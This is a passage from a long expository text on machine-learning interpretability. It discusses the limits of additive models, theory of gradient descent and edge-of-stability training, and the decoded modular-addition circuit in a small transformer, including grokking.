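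Adding age solves the problem only because the groups in this example don't differ in any other way. In real data, people with weak immune systems might be more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, and then the vaccine would still look less effective than it is. In the pneumonia data, the hidden difference was treatment. A hospital can't fix the asthma term by adding treatment as an input, because it needs the prediction before it decides on the treatment.

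More data won't help either. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) develops confidence intervals for each curve of an additive model, which indicate how far the curve might move if the model were retrained on new data. Caruana and colleagues had estimated this by training on 100 resampled versions of their data, which is slow. Fang and colleagues changed the learning algorithm to average its trees instead of adding them up, so that they could calculate the intervals directly. The intervals are useful for details such as the jump at 86. But if the flu table covered 200 million people in the same proportions, the interval for the vaccine term without age would shrink to a narrow range around +0.38.

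### Equally accurate models with different curves

In the flu example, the model with age predicts better, so a careful analyst would probably choose it. But when two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model may be about as accurate whichever one it relies on. An extreme case is the flat whose area appears in both square metres and square feet. The inputs don't have to be copies of each other, or even have a straight-line relationship. Researchers call it *concurvity* when a combination of other inputs' curves can closely match one input's curve.

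Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) demonstrate this with artificial data in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. The outcome depended directly on three inputs, X₁, X₅ and X₆, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. X₅ was roughly the square of another input, X₃. A model with the three correct inputs had a typical error of 0.528. With X₃ in place of X₅, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Yet the second model has a clear curve for X₃, which affects the outcome only through other variables, and no curve for X₅.

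*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) cautions that when inputs are strongly correlated, several learning algorithms may agree on a curve partly because they all tend to produce smooth ones, which would make their agreement weaker evidence for the curve.

With real data, the choice of algorithm can change the answer to a politically important question. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained additive models on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. One model showed no effect of race, while another with similar accuracy showed a strong effect.

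The model that showed no effect of race came from an algorithm that always works next on the input that reduces the error most. It tends to ignore inputs with a modest influence and rely on correlated ones instead. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't prove that a model treats racial groups alike, just as SCHUFA's list of criteria doesn't show that age makes no difference. The algorithm's average loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an algorithm that takes the inputs in turn, but its loss for Asian defendants was 6.5% higher. That figure is uncertain because there were only 31 Asian defendants, though the same algorithm also did worse for small groups in a larger data set on incomes.

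*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) uses the name *Rashomon set* for all the models that are almost equally accurate on a problem, after an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a way to approximate this set for additive models. In one test, they drew 10,000 good models for predicting death in intensive care. One input measured how well patients' lungs transferred oxygen to the blood. In 7,012 of the models, risk dropped suddenly when this input was about 330, but in some of the others it rose suddenly. Only about one patient in 8,000 fell into that narrow range, so the risk a model assigned there had almost no effect on its accuracy.

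Chang and colleagues had noticed a drop at 332 in the same collection of records and explained it differently. Their explanation was that hospitals often did not take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. That should have put many patients at 332, so the two groups may have prepared the data differently. Under either explanation, a doctor can't learn anything about oxygen from the drop.

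Having many good models makes it harder to learn about the world from any one of them, but it helps users who want to edit a model. Zhong and colleagues describe a diabetes model whose curve for blood pressure had an implausible jump at around 60. When a user asked for a curve that only falls, the program found a good model with one within 0.04 seconds. No model in the set had a completely level curve at that point, and the nearest kept a small step.

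This kind of editing is safest when the data don't determine the shape of the curve. The asthma term is a different case, because the data do show fewer deaths among patients with asthma. Correcting that term may take the model out of the set of accurate models, and a program that moved the model back into the set would undo part of the correction.

Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one, although this gives them more graphs to read. If asthma lowers the predicted risk in all the models, the pattern is probably in the data and needs an explanation. If it does so in only some, doctors can choose one of the others.

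### How accurate additive models are today

In 2019 Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote that some fields preferred additive models even though these were known to perform worse than more complex ones. Recent comparisons on data in tables, such as patient records, are more favorable to additive models.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested readable methods on 216 real data sets, including the explainable boosting machine, a direct descendant of the pneumonia model. It ranked first on the 137 data sets where the outcome was a quantity, although its scores were not significantly better than those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. On the 79 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, it led only slightly, and no measured property of the data reliably predicted which method would do best. Death from pneumonia is a yes-or-no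 outcome, so a hospital would have to try several methods on its own records to find the best one.

Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with one another, so their results can't show whether readability reduces accuracy. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. They tested a new additive model with pairs on 300 data sets, against about 30 other methods, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Without having its settings tuned for each data set, the model came close to the best methods but did not match them, ranking 7th of 32 at choosing a category and 11th of 29 at predicting a quantity.

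The same researchers tested models on cases unlike those they had seen, which a hospital's model might meet when a new group of patients arrives. They cut a connected region out of each data set, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on 18 of the 22 data sets in the final comparison. The average advantage was 0.25 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, but it falls to about 0.10 when two data sets are excluded.

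These results don't show that a doctor could read the model. It has a term for every pair of inputs, whereas the pneumonia model kept only ten pairs. With the 46 pneumonia inputs, a doctor would have 1,035 heat maps to check. Dimitriadis and colleagues also found that some curves and surfaces had elaborate shapes in regions with no data.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even one heat map from an accurate additive model is often too irregular for an expert to compare with what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative allows only one smooth hill or valley per pair of variables and, in the main tests, at most 15 of them. On bicycle rental data, its typical error was 66, about a third higher than the 49 of an explainable boosting machine with unrestricted pairs. An explainable boosting machine without pairs had an error of 100.

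## Gradient descent: what can be proved about a learning algorithm

The additive model of reoffending in Broward County showed no effect of race, partly because of how its learning algorithm chose between correlated inputs. Someone could read every curve in the model without discovering this. To explain why a model has its particular parameters, people also need to understand how the algorithm learned them.

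Neural networks nearly always learn by some form of gradient descent. On the simplest loss functions, mathematicians can prove where it ends up and how quickly it gets there. They can prove less as the models become more realistic.

### From one parameter to least squares

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and the loss is ½λw², a bowl whose lowest point is at w = 0. The number λ is the bowl's curvature, so a larger λ means steeper sides. The gradient, or slope of the loss, is λw. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size η and subtracts the result from w:

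w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

After t steps, w is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. So w shrinks to zero from every starting value exactly when 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1, which means 0 < η < 2/λ.

If λ is 4, the limit on η is 0.5. Suppose w starts at 1. With η = 0.45, each step multiplies w by −0.8, giving −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51. With η = 0.55, the multiplier is −1.2, so w jumps from one side of the minimum to the other and moves further away each time, giving −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73. With η = 0.5, w alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

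The least-squares loss is the same kind of bowl in more dimensions. Let X be the table of inputs, with a row for each example and a column for each parameter in w, and let y be the list of outcomes. The loss ½‖Xw − y‖² has the curvature matrix XᵀX. This matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature, and gradient descent repeats the one-parameter calculation along each. Training therefore converges from every start exactly when η is positive and below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The solution is unique exactly when the smallest curvature is above zero, meaning that no column of X is a linear combination of the others.

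For the rent line, the two curvatures are about 16,400 and 0.49, so the step size η has to stay below 0.00012. With η = 0.0001, the error in the flatter direction takes about 14,000 steps to halve. If the landlord first subtracts the mean of 60 m² from every area, the fitted line is the same, but the curvatures become 2,000 and 4. With η = 0.0005, the price per square metre is then correct after one step, and the error in the constant halves about every 350 steps. Anyone who knows the theory can predict this improvement without running the program, so gradient descent on this problem passes the test of understanding that Stein and Raidl propose.

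When the smallest curvature is zero, training still converges, but the result depends on where it started. Suppose the landlord adds each flat's heated area as a second input, and it equals the floor area in all four flats. With the constant held at €230, the loss depends only on the sum of the two prices per square metre and is lowest when that sum is 9. Every step changes both prices by the same amount, so their difference never changes. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (4.5, 4.5), and training that starts at (6, 0) ends at (7.5, 1.5).

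Both models fit the four flats equally well. But for a new flat of 80 m² with only 60 m² heated, the first predicts 230 + 360 + 270 = €860 and the second 230 + 600 + 90 = €920. So a complete theory of training can explain why the predictions differ, but it can't show which is better.

### A network with two parameters

The smallest network with more than one layer multiplies its input by b and then by a, so f(x) = abx. A suitable loss for training it to return its input unchanged is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair (a, b) with ab = 1 minimizes this loss, such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (−4, −0.25), and all these pairs give the same function.

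The gradient is (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. Theorists often begin with *gradient flow*, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, a and b change at these rates:

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −(ab − 1)a

The rate of change of a² − b² is therefore −2(ab − 1)ab + 2(ab − 1)ab = 0, so a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training. The final parameters depend heavily on the starting ones, but they can be calculated from this value and the condition ab = 1. If training starts at (2, 0.1), a² − b² is 3.99, which gives a = 2.06 and b = 0.49 at the end. If it starts at (0.1, 2), it ends at (0.49, 2.06).

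Real training takes steps of a finite size, and the curvature then limits where it can settle. At a minimum, the curvature matrix is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | a² |

At a minimum (a, b), the curvature is 0 along the valley of minima and a² + b² across it. Researchers call the largest curvature the *sharpness*. By the rule for a bowl, gradient descent can settle stably at a minimum only if a² + b² is below 2/η, where η is the step size. The balanced minimum (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2 and is stable for any step size below 1, while (2.06, 0.49) has a sharpness of 4.46 and is stable only for step sizes below 0.45.

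With η = 0.6, a start at (2, 0.1) therefore has to end somewhere else:

| Step | a | b | ab | Loss | a² − b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 0.69 | 3.07 |
| 2 | 1.30 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The loss rises twice before it falls steeply, and training settles near (1.08, 0.93), where the sharpness is 2.02. The last column shows why. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so large jumps across the valley make the two weights more equal and move training towards flatter minima. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, proved a general version for chains of any length. For a large set of starting points and step sizes, no step raises the sharpness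 of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current position.

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derived the exact step size at which convergence fails. For the two-parameter network it is

η\* = min{1, 8 / (s + √(s² − 16(ab − 1)))}, where s = a² + b² at the start.

For a start at (2, 0.1), this is about 0.85. The formula holds for almost all starts, meaning that a random start has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is (1, −1), from which small steps lead to (0, 0). Both gradients are zero there, so training stops with the loss still at ½.

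Just below the critical step size, training becomes chaotic. Any patch of starts near the boundary between those that converge and those that diverge, however small, contains some that lead to minima with enormous weights and others that lead to (0, 0). Random starts from the patch reach minima with every possible sharpness below 2/η, so knowing the start more precisely doesn't narrow down the result. If the loss also penalizes large weights, the boundary becomes a fractal, with finer detail at every scale.

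Liang and Montúfar contrast this chaos with the stable behaviour at smaller step sizes. When there is no penalty, the chaos does not affect the learned function, because the network returns its input at every minimum. Larger networks usually have minima that give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on new inputs, as in the example of the heated flats.

### Convergence theorems for very wide networks

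Experiments had long shown that gradient descent can reduce the training loss of large networks to zero, even though the loss is not convex (bowl-shaped). *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged. If the layer is wide enough and no two training inputs point in the same or opposite directions, the squared error falls to zero at an exponential rate, with high probability over the random starting weights.

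The proof follows the predictions instead of the weights. Let u be the list of predictions for the n training examples and y the list of correct answers. Under gradient flow,

du/dt = H(y − u)

where the entry of H for examples i and j measures how strongly training on example j moves the prediction for example i. In a very wide network, thousands of weights can each move a tiny amount and together change the output a great deal. H then stays almost constant, and the errors shrink much as w did in the bowl.

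The required width grows as n⁶, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is 10¹⁸ hidden units, before including the other factors in the bound. Du and colleagues expected that a finer analysis would lower this requirement. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) extended the result to deep networks and to stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. The extended result also requires the width to grow as a power of the number of examples and the number of layers.

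These theorems guarantee a low training loss, but they do not show that the network has learned anything true. Du and colleagues require only that the labels be bounded, so their guarantee applies equally to a network that memorizes random labels.

The theory behind the proofs can also describe the function the network learns. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a sufficiently wide network of this kind, trained with small steps on squared error, learns a function given by a known formula. The formula predicts new cases from the training answers, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity between inputs called the *neural tangent kernel*. Theorists can calculate this measure from the network's design and predict how large the errors on new data will be.

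But the limit leaves out much of what makes neural networks useful. The activity inside the network hardly changes from its random starting state, so the network doesn't develop features suited to the task. As a result, the theory often overestimates how much data a network needs. Simon and colleagues call such training *lazy*, in contrast to *rich* training, in which the internal activity adapts to the data.

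They illustrate the difference by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights barely moved, although the loss fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used, so the multiplier alone determined whether the larger network learned the structure of its task. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) notes that convergence proofs also exist for rich training, mainly for networks with two layers.

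*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers a much broader range of designs, including a form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It shows that, for almost all starting weights, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches a region where the gradient is smaller than a chosen threshold. The result requires one layer to have more units than the number of training examples times the number of outputs per example. For 1,000 examples with ten outputs each, 10,001 units would be enough, which is far more realistic than 10¹⁸. A language model trained on trillions of tokens still falls well short of the required width, although Wang notes that the condition may be stricter than necessary.

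A small gradient does not always mean a small loss, because the quantity that links the two can shrink during training. But Wang proves that, outside a negligible set of parameters, any point where the gradient is exactly zero is a global minimum. The theorem does not show which minimum a training run approaches. It also doesn't guarantee good predictions for new cases, since it holds even when the answers in the training data are arbitrary.

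### Training at the edge of stability

Wang's theorem also requires steps small enough for the loss to fall every time, a condition gradient descent rarely meets in practice. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained many kinds of network, using all the training examples at every step, and measured the sharpness during training. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, the value above which gradient descent diverges on a quadratic loss. It then stayed at or just above that value, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run.

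One of their networks learned from 5,000 small photographs with a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. After the sharpness crossed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth in growing jumps, as they would in a bowl. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training recovered. In another run, the researchers cut the step size partway through, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new threshold.

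Smaller steps can keep gradient descent stable, but training then takes many more of them. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to stay below the threshold, and 1,000 with a larger one. With infinitely small steps, the sharpness of a standard image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so the step size would have to be below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout training.

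Later work explained why training doesn't fly apart. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x away from their average position w̄, in the direction u of greatest curvature. If S is the sharpness at w̄, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term pushes the weights back across the valley, and its sign changes with x, so it averages out. The last term doesn't average out, because x² is never negative. Subtracting it moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and larger swings move them further. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings die down. The two-parameter network showed a similar effect when its jumps made a and b more equal, although its sharpness ended well below the threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function for which they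 proved that the final sharpness lies close to 2/η, as it does in large networks.

The exact path of the swings is often chaotic when several directions reach the threshold together. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore gave up on the exact path and derived an equation for its average. When only one direction is at the threshold, the equation is

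dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at 2/η, so it can be calculated instead of measured. In experiments on several practical types of network, the resulting smooth curve stayed close to the real training path over thousands of steps, whereas gradient flow drifted away. The theory also predicted the size of the swings.

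The central flow is derived informally and supported by experiments, so it has no proven guarantee. Researchers have to solve it numerically for a particular network and data set to see where it leads. It also does not explain why the sharpness tends to rise, which remains an open question.

Almost all practical training uses random batches, for which the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) extends the study of large steps to random batches for a common classification loss, but it analyses the stability of the loss rather than the sharpness. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) cites results showing that with very large steps, convergence cannot be guaranteed from every starting point.

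### Whether some learning opacity is irreducible

Stein and Raidl suspect that some learning opacity is irreducible. They base this on a comparison between training and complex natural systems, such as the weather or an ecosystem, whose behaviour is hard to predict even for people who know the rules. Training shares three properties with these systems, all essential to how networks learn. It is sensitive to how it starts, its parts influence one another through feedback, and it depends on its surroundings, which for a network are the training data.

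Their evidence that learning is sensitive to the starting weights concerns the rule for drawing those weights at random, not the exact weights. In experiments by Glorot and Bengio, changing only the range of the random weights altered the test error by up to 12%. He et al. found a network that learned with one rule but not with another. According to Stein and Raidl, engineers have few principles for choosing the rule and often have to guess.

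Theory has made the choice of starting weights less of a guess than Stein and Raidl suggest. A standard calculation shows that the size of the starting weights should be inversely proportional to the square root of a layer's width, so that signals neither die out nor explode as they pass through the network. If the last layer's starting weights are scaled down further, training becomes rich instead of lazy. An engineer who knows this can predict an important effect of the starting rule without running the network, as Stein and Raidl's test requires.

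The exact starting weights also matter. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, changed the copy very slightly and trained both on identical batches. If they made the change early enough, altering a single weight could send the copy to a different minimum. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and the distance between the two networks didn't grow exponentially the way it would in textbook chaos. Networks that had already learned another task were far more stable, although more of this earlier training made some language models less stable.

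Kwok and colleagues tested whether two minima are separate by measuring how much the loss rises on a straight line between them. In the two-parameter network, the loss is zero at both (2.06, 0.49) and (0.49, 2.06) but 0.19 halfway between. The minima are separate by this measure, but the network computes the same function at both, and we can use the conserved quantity to predict which one a given start leads to. Sensitivity alone therefore doesn't make training opaque. The chaos near the critical step size is better evidence for Stein and Raidl's view, because no improvement in measurement makes the end point predictable there.

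They argue that feedback prevents anyone from solving the equations for a realistic network, because each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the other weights. Researchers must then rely on experiments, which they may design to favour the result they want or describe in poorly defined terms. This is a fair account of much of the field. But a and b also influence each other at every step, and their equations are easy to solve. At the edge of stability, feedback even makes training more predictable, because it holds the sharpness near 2/η in networks whose individual weights nobody can follow.

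The dependence on data is the hardest of the three to analyze theoretically. The convergence theorems above hold for almost any answers in the training data, so they can't explain what a network learns from one data set and not from another. The order of the data matters too. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a network that classified shapes did better or worse on new images depending on whether it saw simple shapes first, and for how long. Simon and colleagues, who are far more optimistic about theory, admit that no one has yet found a simple description of realistic data.

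Even so, Stein and Raidl's conclusion doesn't quite follow. They are probably right that removing these properties would change how networks learn. But people can understand a complex process without making it simpler, as the central flow shows for one aspect of training. Stein and Raidl allow for this when they suggest that a coarser description of training might be promising.

Simon and colleagues take that route. They point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient, and see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity. Their difference with Stein and Raidl is partly one of wording, since Stein and Raidl also say that access is not the problem and trace the opacity to complexity. Both groups expect little from following individual weights in a large network, but they disagree about how much a theory of averages and general patterns can explain. Such a theory already explains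 some of the behaviour of the loss and the sharpness. There is much less theory about which patterns in the data a particular network will learn, or about surprises such as grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new cases long after it has fitted its training data.

### Tracing an output to training examples

A person who receives a prediction may care less about the whole course of training than about which examples were responsible for that prediction. For least squares there is an exact answer. The rent line's prediction for a flat of 80 m² is a weighted sum of the four rents it learned from:

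−0.05 × 500 + 0.15 × 660 + 0.35 × 900 + 0.55 × 1,020 = €950

The weights depend only on the floor areas. If the rent of the 70 m² flat rises by €40, the prediction rises by 0.35 × 40 = €14. The smallest flat has a negative weight because a higher rent there would make the line less steep. Unlike the landlord's comparison with two similar flats, this explanation reflects how the model was fitted. A similar formula holds in the limit of very wide networks with lazy training, where the weights come from the neural tangent kernel.

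Outside that limit, an example's influence depends on the state of the network when the network is trained on it. The perceptron whose weights depended on the order of its three examples is a simple case. In both orders, only the example presented first changed the weights, so a different example produced the change each time.

A record of every step would remove the training-opacity that Søgaard finds in perceptrons, because someone could replay the training and identify the example responsible. For a large network, even a full record would not show what would have happened without a given example, because removing it changes all the later steps. The direct test is to train again without the example and compare the outputs. Koh and Liang's experiment with one slightly altered training image shows how large such effects can be.

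Changes to the starting weights or the order of the batches can alter an output on their own. When either varies between runs, researchers have to compare many runs with the example and many without it. For a large language model, this takes too much computation to do for more than a tiny share of the training data.

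## A small network whose parameters have been decoded: modular addition

For one small task, researchers have worked out from a trained network's parameters how it calculates its answers.

Modular addition, written (a + b) mod p, means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by p and keeping the remainder. People do this with p = 12 when they work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113 and then decoded its weights.

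The network has about 227,000 parameters. Each number from 0 to 112 has an *embedding*, a list of 128 values learned during training. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, combines the embeddings of the two numbers being added. The result passes through 512 hidden units to an output layer, which gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. The network outputs the answer with the highest score. The design does not treat the inputs as quantities, so before training, the number 5 is no closer to 4 than to 90.

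### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding turns the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for b. The attention layer and the hidden units then combine the two points according to the trigonometric identities

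cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer uses one more identity to score each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is therefore cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). It reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of p, meaning that c is the correct remainder. The network needs no separate step to reduce a + b mod p, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

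Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4. Neighbouring numbers are 360° / 7 = 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

(−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9°, the angle for 2, and 9 mod 7 is 2. The candidate c = 2 scores cos(2π × 7/7) = 1, and c = 3 scores cos(2π × 6/7), or about 0.62.

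A small error elsewhere in the network could close that gap. Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently around the circle, so they give their second-highest scores to different candidates:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
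| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With 113 numbers the problem is worse. A candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, that candidate's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

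*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, the paper's formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by a tenth of the maximum score. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks from different starting weights, and each used three to five frequencies, though not the same ones.

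### Evidence that the network works this way

Any list of 113 values can be written as a mixture of waves with 56 possible frequencies. In the embeddings, only six of these frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later layers used five of the six. The weights from the hidden units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity.

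Patterns like these could be by-products of some other calculation, so Nanda and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten patterns between hidden units and scores | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five waves | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
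| Remove the ten patterns and keep everything else | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so without the ten patterns this one did worse than guessing. Some replacements lowered the loss, presumably by removing noise. The contrast with the last row is much better evidence than these improvements, which are large in percentage terms but hardly matter in practice because the loss was already close to zero.

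### Understanding the method without following the weights

Someone who knows the method can imitate the network by calculating five cosines for each of the 113 candidates. With a pocket calculator and ten seconds per cosine, this takes about an hour and a half. Working through the network's 227,000 parameters at one multiplication a second would take more than two and a half days, so decoding the parameters did not make the network simulatable weight by weight. The shorter calculation simulates the explanation, which accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

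Most single weights in this transformer still have no obvious meaning, because the waves appear only in combinations of many weights. Simpler networks are easier to read. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden units and no attention layer, using p = 23. The weights from the 23 numbers to any one hidden unit traced a cosine wave. Anyone who knows the unit's frequency, phase (the wave's starting angle) and size can work out what each of these weights should be, so the network is decomposable, although working through its calculation by hand would still be tedious.

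Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that a similar network with p = 97 learned square waves instead of smooth ones, with most of a unit's incoming weights close to one of two values. In networks of this size that Swaroop built by hand, square input waves gave slightly higher accuracy than cosines (98.5% compared with 97.9%).

### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose steeply to nearly 100%, an example of grokking.

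Once the method was decoded, Nanda and colleagues could look for progress before the jump, using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the network's output. If it falls, the waves are becoming good enough to solve the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely raise the loss of a network that has only memorized its examples, because memorized answers are spread over all frequencies.

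These measures divide the training into three phases:

- **Memorization, up to pass 1,400.** The excluded loss falls along with the ordinary training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, up to pass 9,400.** The ordinary losses stay flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall. The network increasingly uses waves even for examples it had memorized.
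- **Cleanup, up to pass 14,000.** The memorized part disappears and the loss on new pairs drops suddenly.

The main cause seems to be weight decay, a part of the learning algorithm that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The wave method can work with smaller weights than memorization can, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something with a similar effect, the networks never grokked.

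Both measures rely on the five frequencies, which the researchers knew only from the finished network. They mention that one could instead remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn and take the largest effect. But this works only for someone who already expects waves, and neither version predicts when the jump will come.

Newer work suggests that the waves form earlier than these phases imply. Swaroop trained some networks with wrong answers for 30% of their examples. These networks never generalized, with an accuracy of 0.40% on other pairs, worse than guessing. Swaroop then read the dominant frequency and phases from each hidden unit's weights and rebuilt the networks with perfect waves. The rebuilt networks were 95.8% accurate. The procedure also recovered much of the method from networks that had only just memorized their examples. A check with random weights indicated that the procedure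 itself did not account for these results.

This shows that the parameters contained most of the information the method needs, but the networks weren't using it successfully. Swaroop discarded everything in the weights except the waves, a step that makes sense only to someone who already knows the solution. Anyone who reads an algorithm in a network's weights therefore still has to check that the algorithm produces the network's answers.

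He and colleagues also found that rough waves already form during memorization. At that stage, their network gave correct answers for the training pairs and for the same pairs reversed, such as 4 + 5 when it had trained on 5 + 4, but wrong answers for pairs it had not seen in either order.

### Knowing how a network learns and knowing what it learned

This network illustrates Creel's distinction between the learning algorithm and the learned one. Nanda and colleagues knew every detail of the learning algorithm, a common variant of gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 that used all the training examples at every step. That algorithm contains no circles or cosine waves, and they discovered the network's waves only by studying the trained weights.

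He et al. have since explained part of the connection. They proved that when the starting weights are small, the frequencies inside a hidden unit at first grow independently of one another. The frequency with the largest starting size and the best match between its phases in the incoming and outgoing weights grows increasingly fast and soon dominates the unit. Someone who knows the random starting weights can therefore predict which frequency will dominate.

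The proof applies to an early stage of training, mainly for units that square their input, and it describes the weights as waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training need not find waves just because they can solve the task, and that earlier work had not fully explained why it does. Here, researchers had to know what the network had learned before they could develop a theory of how it learned.

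Networks trained with different learning algorithms can still learn the same method of addition. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two layers of 256 hidden units on addition with p = 31, using many learning algorithms. Some networks only memorized. All those that grokked learned the wave method, but they spread it over different numbers of units. With a standard algorithm, the first layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 units. When the researchers made the learning signal equally strong for every unit, that number rose to 254, while accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

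Networks that used fewer units adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been idle. Networks that used nearly all their units were more robust when the researchers deleted units at random. A person who knew only that a network adds with waves couldn't predict either result.

### The Clock and the Pizza

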